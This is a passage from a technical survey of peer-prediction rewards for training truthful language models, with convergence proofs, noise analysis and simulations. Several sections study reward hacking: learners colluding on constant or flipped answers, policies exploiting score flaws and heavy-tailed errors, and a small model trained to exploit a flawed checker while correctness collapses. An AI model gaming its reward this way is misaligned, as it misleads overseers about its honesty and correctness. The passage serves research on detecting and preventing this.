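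The log-ratio score has the same threshold for constant answers if the expert keeps the forecasts suited to truthful participants. A truthful answer then earns $-0.22 + 0.42a$ and a constant one earns $-0.22 + 0.69(1 - a)$, so a model that gives a constant answer more than 37.5 percent of the time learns to always give it, even if it starts out truthful more often than not.

A KL penalty can also keep the model at an uninformative starting policy. If the reference policy reports the truth and its opposite equally often, the best policy against a copy of itself satisfies $a = \tanh(0.3a/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. When $\beta$ is above 0.3, the only solution is $a = 0$.

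### Why no regret is not enough

Gradient ascent is one learning method among many. A common way to describe a competent learner without naming its algorithm is to say that it has no regret, meaning that its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Feng and colleagues ask whether this is enough to make agents truthful. In their model, Alice and Bob answer a long series of questions. On each one they choose among four strategies, which are to report the signal, flip it, answer 1 or answer 0. Alice's regret after $T$ questions is

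$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is her payment for question $t$ and $r_{i,t}$ is what strategy $i$ would have earned her, given Bob's actual reports. She has no regret if the expected value of this quantity grows more slowly than $T$.

They prove (Theorem 3.1) that for every mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent reports, there are no-regret algorithms with which the two agents never settle on truthful reporting. The theorem also counts it as success if both agents settle on flipping their reports, because no mechanism of this kind can distinguish that from truthful reporting.

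Under the CA mechanism, if Bob always answers 1, the two terms in Alice's payment are equal on every question, so all four of her strategies earn exactly zero. She can therefore answer 1 forever without regret and, by symmetry, so can Bob.

Another mechanism might punish constant answers, so the general proof needs a construction that works against every mechanism. Alice and Bob divide the questions into blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before each block, each of them draws made-up signals with the same frequencies as the real ones, applies one of the four strategies to them, and commits to the resulting reports. They choose the strategy with multiplicative weights, which gives more probability to options that would have earned more in the past.

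Bob's reports are then unrelated to the questions, so Alice's real signals are worth no more to her than her made-up ones. Her regret stays close to what it would be in a game with only made-up signals, where multiplicative weights keeps it small. After $B$ blocks, or about $B^2/2$ questions, her regret is at most on the order of $B^{3/2}$, so her average regret falls to zero even though neither agent has ever used a real signal.

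Feng and colleagues also prove a near converse, that two agents have no regret if they converge to truth or joint flipping under a mechanism such as CA. An observer therefore cannot tell from an agent's lack of regret whether it is truthful. Similarly, a reward that has stopped rising during training does not show that a model is truthful, since a model that always gives the same answer may also have no more reward to gain.

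### Learners that follow accumulated rewards

To rule out such collusion, Feng and colleagues restrict how the agents use their rewards. Each agent keeps a running total $R_i$ of what each strategy would have earned so far, and a fixed rule turns the four totals into probabilities. The rule must treat the strategies alike apart from their totals and never give a higher total a lower probability. If one strategy's lead over the others grows without limit, its probability must approach 1. Multiplicative weights is one such rule:

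$$f_i(R) = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}$$

where $\beta$ is here a learning rate. Another is follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to each total and picks the highest. In the binary CA setting, the family also includes replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary theory in which successful strategies become more common.

Theorem 4.1 covers two agents with positively correlated binary signals under the CA mechanism. If both agents use algorithms from this family that meet one further condition, they converge either to reporting their signals truthfully or to both reporting the opposite. The proof has four steps.

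1. Constant answers never build up a lead. The payments for always answering 1 cancel from one question to the next, so the total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for truth and flipping add up to zero, so at least one of them is never negative, and the agent chooses that strategy with a probability of at least a quarter.

2. Alice and Bob cannot pull in opposite directions forever. Suppose truth is far ahead in Alice's totals and flipping is far ahead in Bob's. In the binary example, truth then loses about 0.6 per question relative to flipping in Alice's totals, and her lead eventually disappears.

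3. From any state without such a conflict, a lucky run of signals and choices can give both agents a large lead for the same strategy. The probability of such a run is always above some fixed positive number. Since the agents get unlimited attempts, one of them eventually succeeds.

4. Once both agents have a large lead for the same strategy, it probably keeps growing forever. If it does not, the earlier steps bring the agents back for another attempt.

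The proof gives no useful estimate of how long convergence takes. In the binary example, the lower bound on the probability in the third step is smaller than $10^{-14{,}000}$. Convergence can be much faster than this bound implies, but the theorem guarantees only that it happens eventually.

It also does not favour truth over flipping. The agents start with four equal totals, and truth and flipping are symmetric in the binary example, so the agents end up flipping exactly half the time. A developer would need another reason to expect truth, such as a starting model that is already mostly honest.

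### The correction to the convergence theorem

Feng and colleagues' 2022 conference version omitted the further condition. Its proof shows that the probability of choosing the winning strategy tends to 1, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that each agent eventually chooses that strategy every time. They credit Sergey Alexeev with finding the problem and have fixed it in the current revision.

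An agent can become more and more reliable without meeting that standard. If it reports untruthfully with probability $1/t$ on question $t$, it does so about 7 times in the first thousand questions and about 14 times in the first million, and never stops completely.

The revision therefore limits how often an agent may depart from a strategy that leads by $x$. The probability must be at most $q(x)$, where $q$ never increases and

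$$\int_1^\infty q(x)\,dx < \infty$$

In the fourth step of the proof, the lead grows at least in proportion to the number of questions. The probabilities of departing then add up to a finite number, so each agent departs only finitely many times.

Multiplicative weights meets the condition. If the leading strategy is ahead by $x$, each of the other three has at most $e^{-\beta x}$ times the leader's probability. The probability of choosing one of those three is therefore at most $3e^{-\beta x}$, and the integral is at most $3e^{-\beta}/\beta$. Follow the perturbed leader also meets the condition if the noise has a finite mean.

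The main part of the result still holds without the condition. With probability 1, the agents converge on the same strategy, either truth or flipping, and each agent's probability of choosing it tends to 1.

Ordinary policy-gradient training may only achieve this weaker kind of convergence. Suppose a model is scored against a truthful peer and either reports truthfully or flips its report, with weights that set the log-odds of truth. If $p$ is the probability of truth, the gradient of the expected score with respect to the log-odds is $0.6\,p(1 - p)$, so the updates shrink as the model becomes more honest. The share of flipped reports then falls roughly as $1/(0.6t)$, too slowly for the total number of flips to stay finite. A share that falls to zero is good enough in practice, so the correction hardly affects what the theorem implies for training.

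### How far this is from a language model

The agents in the theorem receive much more feedback than a language model does. After each question, Alice knows her own signal and Bob's reports, so she can calculate what all four strategies would have earned. A language model in training receives scores only for the answers it has sampled. In the first step of the proof, an agent chooses the truthful strategy with at least 25 percent probability whenever that strategy's total reward is not negative. A model that writes free-form text has no such guaranteed minimum, and its probability of giving an unpopular but honest answer may be close to zero.

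The theorem also covers only two agents, two possible signals and four strategies. Feng and colleagues leave open whether any mechanism guarantees truthful convergence with more than two possible signals. They leave learning rules that change over time, such as when developers lower the learning rate during training, to later work. None of the four strategies involves reporting an easily observed feature, such as word count, although in the example above reporting the word count earns 0.5 and reporting truthfully earns only 0.3.

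Finally, Alice and Bob keep separate totals and make independent random choices. Copies of one model share their weights, so the conflict in the second step of the proof cannot arise. This makes it easier for them to settle on a common strategy, truthful or not.

### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a convergence theorem specifically for language models. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. The discriminators receive a peer-prediction score, and the generator receives a reward for agreeing with their majority verdict.

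To compute the score, the software splits a batch of questions into two halves. For each pair of discriminators $i$ and $j$ and each half, it fills a two-by-two table $M$ that counts how often they gave each combination of verdicts. The payment to discriminator $i$ is

$$p_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \det(M_1^{ij}) \cdot \det(M_2^{ij})$$

The determinant of a table is the product of the two counts of agreement minus the product of the two counts of disagreement. It is zero if either discriminator always gives the same verdict. Each half needs at least two questions, since otherwise its determinant is always zero.

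In the binary example with four questions in each half, each determinant has an expected value of $1.8ab$. The halves are independent, so the expected payment from one peer is

$$(1.8ab)^2 = 3.24\,a^2b^2$$

Squaring changes how the agents learn. Under the CA mechanism, Alice's best report depends on whether Bob mostly tells the truth or mostly flips. With squaring, only the size of $b$ matters, so Alice does at least as well with $a = 1$ as with any other value, whatever Bob does. Chen and colleagues call truth a dominant strategy in this sense.

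Flipping every report ($a = -1$) earns exactly the same reward as reporting truthfully ($a = 1$), even when every peer is truthful. Gradient ascent therefore moves an agent towards truth if its own starting value of $a$ is positive and towards flipping if it is negative. Unlike under CA, a truthful majority cannot correct an agent that starts with a negative $a$.

The dominance result also assumes that agents base their reports only on their own signals. Two agents who both base their reports on the word count would expect a payment of 9, compared with 3.24 for two truthful agents.

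The discriminators learn by online mirror descent, a relative of multiplicative weights. After each round, a discriminator updates its probability of giving verdict $v$ on a question as follows:

$$\pi^{\text{new}}(v) \propto \pi^{\text{old}}(v)\,\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \pi(v)}\right)$$

where $u$ is its expected payment and $\eta$ the learning rate. Chen and colleagues state that each agent's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. They also claim last-iterate convergence to a unique truthful equilibrium, meaning that the policies themselves converge and not merely their average over time.

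This does not contradict Theorem 3.1 of Feng and colleagues, which shows only that some no-regret algorithms fail to converge to truthful reports. The regret bound alone does not guarantee truthfulness, since two discriminators who always answer "correct" also have no regret under the determinant score. The convergence theorem needs additional assumptions. The most important is that every policy stays in a neighbourhood of a truthful reference policy, so the theorem covers only agents that are nearly truthful from the beginning.

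Even near the truth, the proof relies on an assumption that fails in the binary example. It assumes that each agent's expected payment is concave (curves downwards) in its own policy, but in that example the payment is proportional to $a^2$, which curves upwards everywhere. The proof also requires strict monotonicity for the game as a whole, which Chen and colleagues assert without deriving. Outside the neighbourhood of the truth, the equilibrium is not unique, because flipping every report earns the same payment.

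The conclusion may still hold near truthful reporting for a simpler reason. Both slopes are positive when $a$ and $b$ are close to 1, so gradient ascent pushes both agents back towards 1 if they move slightly away from it.

### Benchmark results without training

Chen and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with three discriminators of about 7 billion parameters each. They first extracted each model's probabilities for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The game then changed these probabilities, but not the models' weights, over ten iterations in batches of eight questions. The table gives percent accuracy before and after the game on two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and a set of very difficult science questions (GPQA).

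| | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.4 → 90.9 | 82.9 → 85.0 | 62.7 → 68.2 | 16.1 → 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.5 → 91.7 | 57.2 → 86.2 | 42.4 → 69.0 | 15.2 → 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | 76.3 → 91.4 | 59.8 → 86.0 | 46.2 → 68.7 | 17.4 → 23.7 |
| Majority vote | 84.2 → 91.8 | 70.7 → 87.0 | 50.8 → 70.7 | 9.2 → 22.5 |

The majority vote after the game also beat the best other method Chen and colleagues tried, by about 9 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on MMLU. Its gains over the best single model before the game were smaller, at 4 and 8 points. On GPQA, all the results were below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options.

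The discriminators probably did not become more truthful. A truthful discriminator reports its own judgment, and these models abandoned many of theirs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B must have changed its choice on at least 29 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions. On the first three benchmarks, the models' accuracies started far apart but finished within about one point of one another, which suggests that the models converged on a shared set of verdicts.

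In one printed example, the generator offered a tree removing a gas from the air as a relationship between a living and a nonliving thing. All three discriminators first reported that this answer was incorrect, but after the game all three rightly judged it correct.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to latent abilities that the score brings out. The models' first verdicts may be a poor guide to what they know, but the update uses only the extracted probabilities and the payments, so it cannot draw on knowledge the models did not already express in those probabilities. The results fit better with pooling several noisy judgments, which can raise accuracy without making any single model more honest.

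### Policy gradient near a strict equilibrium

*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general result for the policy-gradient methods that developers use. It studies games with any finite number of players, each of whom updates a policy from its own rewards. The analysis includes REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Unlike the agents studied by Feng and colleagues, these players don't need to know what they would have earned from other actions.

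The result applies to stable equilibria, where the gradients from any nearby combination of policies point, on balance, back towards the equilibrium. Every strict equilibrium in this setting is stable. If the players start close enough to a stable equilibrium and use small enough steps that shrink at a suitable rate, they converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If the equilibrium is strict, a variant of the method that accumulates the gradient steps before turning them into a policy reaches it exactly in a finite number of updates. The time this takes depends partly on how much a player loses by deviating, and larger losses make convergence faster.

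The binary example fits this framework if we treat the four strategies as the available actions. Under the CA mechanism, an agent with a truthful peer loses 0.3 by giving a constant answer and 0.6 by flipping, so joint truth-telling is a strict equilibrium that attracts nearby policies. Joint flipping attracts nearby policies just as strongly. The uninformative equilibrium is unstable because an agent that deviates alone loses no reward, and small joint deviations grow.

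Giannou and colleagues explain why one cannot expect a guarantee of convergence to an equilibrium from every starting point. A game can have several equilibria, and the players may also cycle without reaching any of them. Even players who start very close to an equilibrium can be carried away from it by an unlucky series of samples. Guarantees without these limits exist only for games with special structure, such as two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Peer prediction is not such a game, because both agents gain when they settle on truthful reports, flipped reports or reports based on a shared cue.

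The theorems also assume that a player stores a separate probability for every action in every situation, but in a neural network, an update on one question changes the answers to others. Giannou and colleagues leave that case to future work.

The loss from deviating also matters for the log-ratio score. In the binary example, a source with truthful peers and an expert with fixed forecasts loses 0.42 by always giving the same answer and 0.83 by flipping its answers. But Qiu and colleagues' Theorem 1 does not guarantee any loss in general. If a false answer scores the same as an honest one, the gradient does not push the source back to honesty after a small departure from their equilibrium.

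Errors in the rewards further limit what such theorems can guarantee. Giannou and colleagues allow quite large random errors in the gradient, because these average out as the steps get smaller, but they require systematic errors to shrink towards zero during training. A fixed flaw in a score, such as an expert's persistent misjudgment of how long the target's answers are, does not shrink. Truth remains the best response to truthful peers if a policy gains less from the flaw than it loses by deviating. If it gains more, the theorem in effect applies to a different game, and policy gradient can converge just as reliably to an untruthful policy that exploits the flaw.

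## Statistics: when noise in the scores can be exploited

Random error in a score (sampling noise) averages out over fresh samples, so it only slows learning. Systematic error is a repeatable gap between the score and truthfulness, and a policy can learn to exploit it. Which kind a developer faces depends partly on the training set-up, because an error that starts out random can become permanent.

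### How many payments it takes to favour truth

In the binary example, a truthful Alice with a truthful peer earns 1 from the CA mechanism with probability 0.4, −1 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. Her mean payment is 0.3 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5 - 0.3^2} \approx 0.64$. A single payment is therefore weak evidence that truth pays. The mean of $n$ payments has a standard error of $0.64/\sqrt{n}$, so it lies two standard errors above zero when

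$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.64}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 18$$

Flipping a report reverses the sign of its payment, so the same 18 payments also separate truth from flipping.

If Bob tells the truth only 55 percent of the time and flips his signal otherwise, Alice's truthful reports earn 0.03 on average. The standard deviation rises slightly to 0.71, and she now needs about 2,200 payments. In a batch of 64, the average payment for truthful reports will be negative about a third of the time. When truthful reports earn 0.3 on average, the batch average is negative less than once in 10,000 batches.

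When lying lowers the reward so little, most of each update is noise, and a small flaw in the score can determine what the model learns. A flaw that adds 0.05 to the reward for always answering 1 is harmless if truthful answers earn 0.3, but if they earn 0.03, always answering 1 earns a higher reward.

### How random errors become permanent

Noise averages out only if answers keep receiving new scores. In offline training, an answer that matched its peers by luck keeps its high score every time the model trains on it. Features unrelated to truthfulness can then appear to raise the score.

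Suppose a fixed dataset has 100 pairs, each with a winning and a losing answer, and 1,000 irrelevant features, such as favourite phrases, each appear in one answer of every pair. On average, a feature would be in the winning answer half the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The feature that is in the winning answer most often would typically be there in about 66 percent of the pairs. With the 120,000 pairs that Qiu and colleagues used, the highest share would be only about 50.5 percent, so a large dataset keeps such accidental rewards small.

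A larger dataset does not correct the mistakes of a frozen expert. Those mistakes depend partly on chance during the expert's training, and another run might have produced different ones. But once its weights are frozen, the expert repeats the same mistake wherever the same circumstances arise. If it underestimates how often targets use bullet points, it can give slightly too high a score to every source that uses them, however many pairs are scored.

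Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, show how much such errors can matter. Let $X$ be an honest answer, $Y$ the answer that the software compares it with, and $\sigma(X)$ a manipulated version of $X$. If the average score $S$ is always within $\epsilon$ of the true mutual information, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S(\sigma(X), Y)] \le I(\sigma(X); Y) + \epsilon \le I(X; Y) + \epsilon \le \mathbb{E}[S(X, Y)] + 2\epsilon$$

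The middle step is the data-processing inequality, so a manipulation can gain at most $2\epsilon$. In the binary example the honest log-ratio score is 0.19, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is large enough for a constant answer to score higher than an honest one. Xu and colleagues call their condition strong because it has to hold for every manipulated text as well as for ordinary ones. Training makes the condition harder to satisfy because it moves the model towards texts the scorer overrates.

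### Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers

When the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question form a DPO pair, noise in the scores will put some pairs in the wrong order. Suppose each score contains independent normal noise, and a truthful answer's expected score is half a standard deviation of that noise above an untruthful one's. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so the truthful answer scores higher with probability $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.64$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

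Selecting the highest- and lowest-scoring answers improves these odds. With two truthful and two untruthful answers to each question, about 30 percent of the selected pairs contain two answers of the same kind, and the model learns nothing about truthfulness from them. In the other pairs, the truthful answer scores higher almost three-quarters of the time. But the size of the gap between the two scores is poor evidence of quality, because the highest and lowest of four scores differ by about two standard deviations on average even if all four answers have the same expected score.

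Wrong labels that are unrelated to the text weaken the training signal towards truthful answers but do not reverse it, unless the model memorises individual pairs. When the truthful answer wins 64 percent of the time, about 50 pairs are enough to put its lead two standard errors above zero. The DPO loss is then lowest when the model assigns a 64 percent probability to the truthful answer being preferred. With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the starting odds of the truthful answer over the untruthful one by almost 300.

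Errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones, even at a similar overall rate. Suppose the longer answer in each pair has its score raised by one standard deviation regardless of content, and the truthful answer is longer in half the pairs. The truthful answer still wins 61 percent of the pairs, but the longer answer wins 75 percent, so the model learns to write long answers more strongly than truthful ones. If the untruthful answer is longer in 80 percent of the pairs, the truthful one wins only 46 percent. A model that could vary length and truthfulness separately would still learn to write long, truthful answers, but a model whose long answers tend to be untruthful would learn to give more of them.

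### Why log-ratio scores can be extreme

The log-ratio score of a written answer is a sum over the tokens $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ of the target's text:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k \Big[\log \Pr(a_k \mid a_{<k}, A_s) - \log \Pr(a_k \mid a_{<k})\Big]$$

where $a_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before $a_k$. Small but consistent errors add up faster than large random ones. Over 500 tokens, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 per token produce a total error of about 22, while a constant error of 0.1 per token produces a total of 50. A shared style can affect hundreds of tokens in the same direction.

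A single token can also change the score a lot. If the expert first gave a rare name in the target a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, and the source's use of the name raises that chance to one half, that token alone adds about 13 to the score, compared with 0.47 for a match in the binary example. The score can't exceed $-\log \Pr(A_t)$, which is about 700 for a 500-token answer if the expert's first forecast averages −1.4 per token. It has no lower limit, because a source can push the expert's probability for the target arbitrarily close to zero.

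A correct first forecast would make large positive scores rare for a source that knows nothing about the target. For any source answer, the average ratio of the two forecasts is

$$\sum_{a} \Pr(a)\,\frac{\Pr(a \mid A_s)}{\Pr(a)} = 1$$

By Markov's inequality, the score then reaches $t$ with probability at most $e^{-t}$. Luck would produce a score of 20 or more less than once in 400 million answers. If scores that high are frequent, either the source's text carries information about the target's or the expert's first forecast is wrong.

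### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers rely on a KL penalty to limit the damage from errors in a reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when this works. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the quality the developer wants and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

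If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence. When the error causes the heavy tail, this policy need not produce better answers than the starting model. The proof takes all outputs with a reward above a threshold $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, at a KL cost of roughly

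$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

where $\bar F(t)$ is the starting probability of a reward above $t$. Take $c = 10$ and a heavy tail with $\bar F(t) = 1/t^3$. Raising $t$ from a thousand to a million cuts the cost from about 0.15 to 0.0003, while the gain stays at 10 or more. With the lighter tail $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, the cost remains close to 10. Under a heavy tail, the model only has to produce an absurdly overrated answer once in a long while.

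Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. They doubt that quality and error are independent in practice. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality and varies only among answers of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields middling answers with large errors.

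To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models trained on preference data to score text. The scores of ordinary model outputs appeared light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the highest-scoring one was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are encouraging for such reward models, but the tails of a log-ratio score depend on how badly the expert can misjudge a text.

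The theorem applies to policies that maximise average reward minus a KL penalty, but common training methods do not optimise exactly this. DPO ignores the size of the gap between two scores. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, so no adjusted reward in a group of four can exceed 1.73. For example, raw rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 100 become −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73. This limits the influence of the extreme score, but that answer still dominates the update, and the differences among the other three almost disappear.

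### Bounded scores

A more direct remedy is a score that cannot take extreme values. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace ordinary mutual information with a version based on total variation:

$$I_{\text{TV}}(X; Y) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{x,y} \big|\Pr(x, y) - \Pr(x)\Pr(y)\big|$$

This quantity never exceeds 1. A language model acting as a critic estimates it by reading pairs of texts and judging whether both texts in each pair come from the same task, such as summarising the same article. The score is the share of genuine pairs that the critic accepts minus the share of mismatched pairs that it accepts. In the binary example, the best critic accepts matching answers, which gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. This equals the truthful CA score, so the method in effect extends the CA mechanism to free text. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025)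 proves that total variation is the only f-divergence whose best critic can give such a bounded yes-or-no verdict.

Robertson and Koyejo also prove a limit on how much ordinary mutual information can be established from samples alone. Their theorem covers methods that use only which of $N$ pairs of texts coincide and no other information about the distribution. Such a method cannot reliably certify more than $\log(2kN^2)$, where a larger $k$ makes this limit more certain to hold. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $k = 20$, the limit is about 17.5, and each additional unit requires 1.65 times as many pairs. For total variation, the corresponding limit is $1 - 1/(2kN^2)$, which is almost the maximum. An expert that can read the texts has information that the theorem excludes, so this is a worst-case argument against trusting very large log-ratio averages.

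Their experiments give the bounded score some support. They altered summaries of Reddit posts without changing the content, for example by flipping the case of letters or inserting tags. The bounded score still ranked a pair of faithful summaries above a mixed pair 71 to 76 percent of the time, and a log-probability score did so 55 to 62 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues tested a wider set of manipulations, including empty filler and rephrasing, on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The log-ratio score rose significantly in 7 of 30 tests, and two bounded scores did so in none. A language model that judged quality directly gave manipulated texts higher marks in 18 to 26 of the tests, depending on the model.

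Passing such a test means only that Xu and colleagues found no significant increase in the score, often in samples of about 200 texts. They chose the manipulations in advance, whereas training reinforces whichever ones raise the score. They therefore recommend adding an adversary that searches for ways to raise it. Robertson and Koyejo warn that a participant could pad an answer with as much detail shared with other answers as possible, whether or not it is useful. A bound limits how much this raises the score, but the padded answer can still rank first.

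Bounded scores also discard information about how good an answer is. When Xu and colleagues degraded texts, the bounded score for whole texts did not fall significantly in 15 of 37 tests, compared with 5 for the log-ratio score. Another bounded score, which checks one statement at a time, did so in only 3, but it requires extra model calls to extract and check the statements. In Robertson and Koyejo's peer-review data, faithful reviews scored 0.901 and reviews that manipulated the results scored 0.893, presumably because both were recognisably about the same paper. A wrong answer is usually as easy to match to its question as a right one, so every answer in a GRPO group could receive the same score.

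Clipping an unbounded reward has a similar drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if its developer clipped the reward.

### A checker that also pays for wrong answers

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when some incorrect answers earn the same reward as correct ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automated checker accepts or rejects each answer, for instance by running software tests. The paper assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

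The simplest case has one correct answer, one wrong answer that the checker accepts, and one that it rejects. Let $p_G$ and $p_H$ be the model's probabilities of giving the correct and the accepted wrong answer, and let $p = p_G + p_H$. If each answer has its own adjustable weight, gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1 - p)(p_H - p_G)$$

When two accepted answers earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start increases its lead. In a neural network, the answers share weights, so learning to give correct answers can also make the accepted wrong ones more likely. Moya and colleagues call this leakage, and it can work in either direction. But a second term in their equation always favours the wrong answers, and it grows as wrong answers make up a larger share of the accepted ones. Average reward can therefore rise while correctness falls.

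The training record can't show whether the checker has accepted wrong answers. It contains the prompts, the answers and the checker's verdicts, and these would all be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor restricted to this record can reliably distinguish the two cases. No correction based on the record, including a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

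Moya and colleagues tested the argument on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the right digits but began with wrong ones, so the model could pass by copying it. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent wrong answers that the checker accepted and 40 percent answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Because they planted the shortcut and taught the model to use it, the experiment shows that training can exploit a checker's errors, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

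Some of this applies directly to peer prediction. If the expert and the targets' answers stay fixed, the same text always gets the same score. The training record is then the same no matter which high-scoring answers are truthful, so a rising score cannot show that truthfulness is rising.

Other parts of the impossibility results do not carry over to peer prediction. Under the CA mechanism, a lone liar among truthful peers earns less on average than it would by telling the truth, whereas the checker rewards an error it accepts as much as a correct answer. Peer-prediction scores also penalise some truthful reports by chance, such as the 10 percent that earn −1 in the binary example, which violates the assumption that every correct answer passes. If the peers learn too, the reward function is no longer fixed. The impossibility results also assume that a developer knows nothing about correctness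 beyond the checker's verdicts, but peer prediction adds the assumption that honest signals correlate in a particular way. Where that assumption holds, it can rule out some of the alternatives that the proof treats as possible, although truthful reporting still earns the same score as everyone flipping their reports.

### What the remedies cost

Adding peers reduces sampling noise, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the signals in the binary example are each correct 89 percent of the time and are independent given the correct answer. If all payments use the same two questions, averaging over many truthful peers can cut the variance of Alice's payment from 0.41 to no lower than 0.21. She would still need about 9 questions, down from 18, because her own mistakes affect every comparison and the peers tend to give the same answer to the earlier question. Because Qiu and colleagues score every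 pair of participants, doubling the number of participants quadruples the expert's work. If the new peers share the old ones' habits, their answers do not correct a systematic error.

New questions and newly sampled answers keep training from repeatedly rewarding the same lucky match, but the developer has to generate and score them. Xu and colleagues suggest repeating judgments mainly when the critic is close to undecided. Repetition doesn't remove errors that the critic makes every time. Replacing or retraining the expert can remove some of those errors, but it also changes the reward while the model is learning.

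Audits address systematic error directly, as long as someone can judge the answers. If 5 percent of high-scoring answers are wrong, checking 59 of them at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. Correcting the model takes more work. Moya and colleagues lower the probability of the errors that audits find, after removing the part of this change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2 percent of the model's test answers were correct, compared with 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of the accepted answers.

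When only some answers are audited, estimating the full correction requires weighting each error found to account for the answers nobody checked. If one answer in four is audited, each error counts four times. If one in a hundred is audited, each error counts a hundred times, which makes the correction much noisier. The method also can't cover answers that have no chance of being audited. If experts can audit only the easier questions, the model may learn to answer those correctly and continue to exploit the score on the others. Audits against an answer key also check accuracy rather than truthfulness.

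## Simulations and experiments with people

Simulations can estimate how often learners become truthful from different starting points, which the convergence theorems leave open. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, compared several scores in this way. Each member of their simulated population follows one strategy, such as truthful reporting or always answering 1, and members gradually switch to strategies that pay better. If $x_k$ is the share of the population that follows strategy $k$, that share changes at the rate

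$$\dot{x}_k = x_k\,(U_k - A)$$

where $U_k$ is the strategy's expected score and $A$ is the population's average score. The measure of robustness is the share of starting mixtures from which the whole population becomes truthful.

### Scores that reward agreement on one task

Under plain agreement, truthful reporting can die out even if most of the population starts out truthful. In the binary example, suppose a share $x$ of the population is truthful and everyone else always answers 1. A truthful agent matches a random peer with probability $0.8x + 0.5(1 - x)$, and an agent who always answers 1 matches with probability $0.5x + (1 - x)$. Truthful reporting spreads only if $x$ is above 0.625. In the runs that Shnayder and colleagues plot, everyone can end up giving the same answer even though at least half of the population starts out truthful.

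The original mechanism of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser has the same weakness. In the simulated version, an agent's reward is the log-probability of her peer's report given her own, which the designer calculates from the known distribution of signals. The log-ratio score with a correct, frozen expert equals this reward minus a term that the source cannot influence. A population would therefore evolve identically under both, which makes this the closest simulation to training with a frozen expert. In one simulated setting, three-quarters of all signals are 1. If the untruthful agents always answer 1, truthfulness spreads only when more than about 82 percent of the population starts out truthful.

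Jurca and Faltings designed a mechanism that pays nothing when everyone gives the same answer, so identical answers are no longer an equilibrium. The simulated populations still moved to mixtures of strategies very close to everyone giving the same answer.

The CA mechanism did much better. With two possible answers, truthful agents took over whatever the starting mixture of truthful and constant agents. The binary example shows why, since truthful agents earn $0.3x$ there and constant agents earn nothing. But truthful agents spread slowly while they are rare. Growing from 1 to 99 percent of the population takes them about 19 times as long as growing from 50 to 99 percent.

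### Results on real grading data

Shnayder and colleagues then used the peer assessments from online courses that were also used in the work on the general CA mechanism. For each of 104 questions, they fitted a model of the essays' hidden quality and the graders' signals. They then started the population from 100 random mixtures of strategies per question and counted how many led to truthful reporting. The strategies included always giving the same grade, grading everything one step too high or too low, and merging neighbouring grades.

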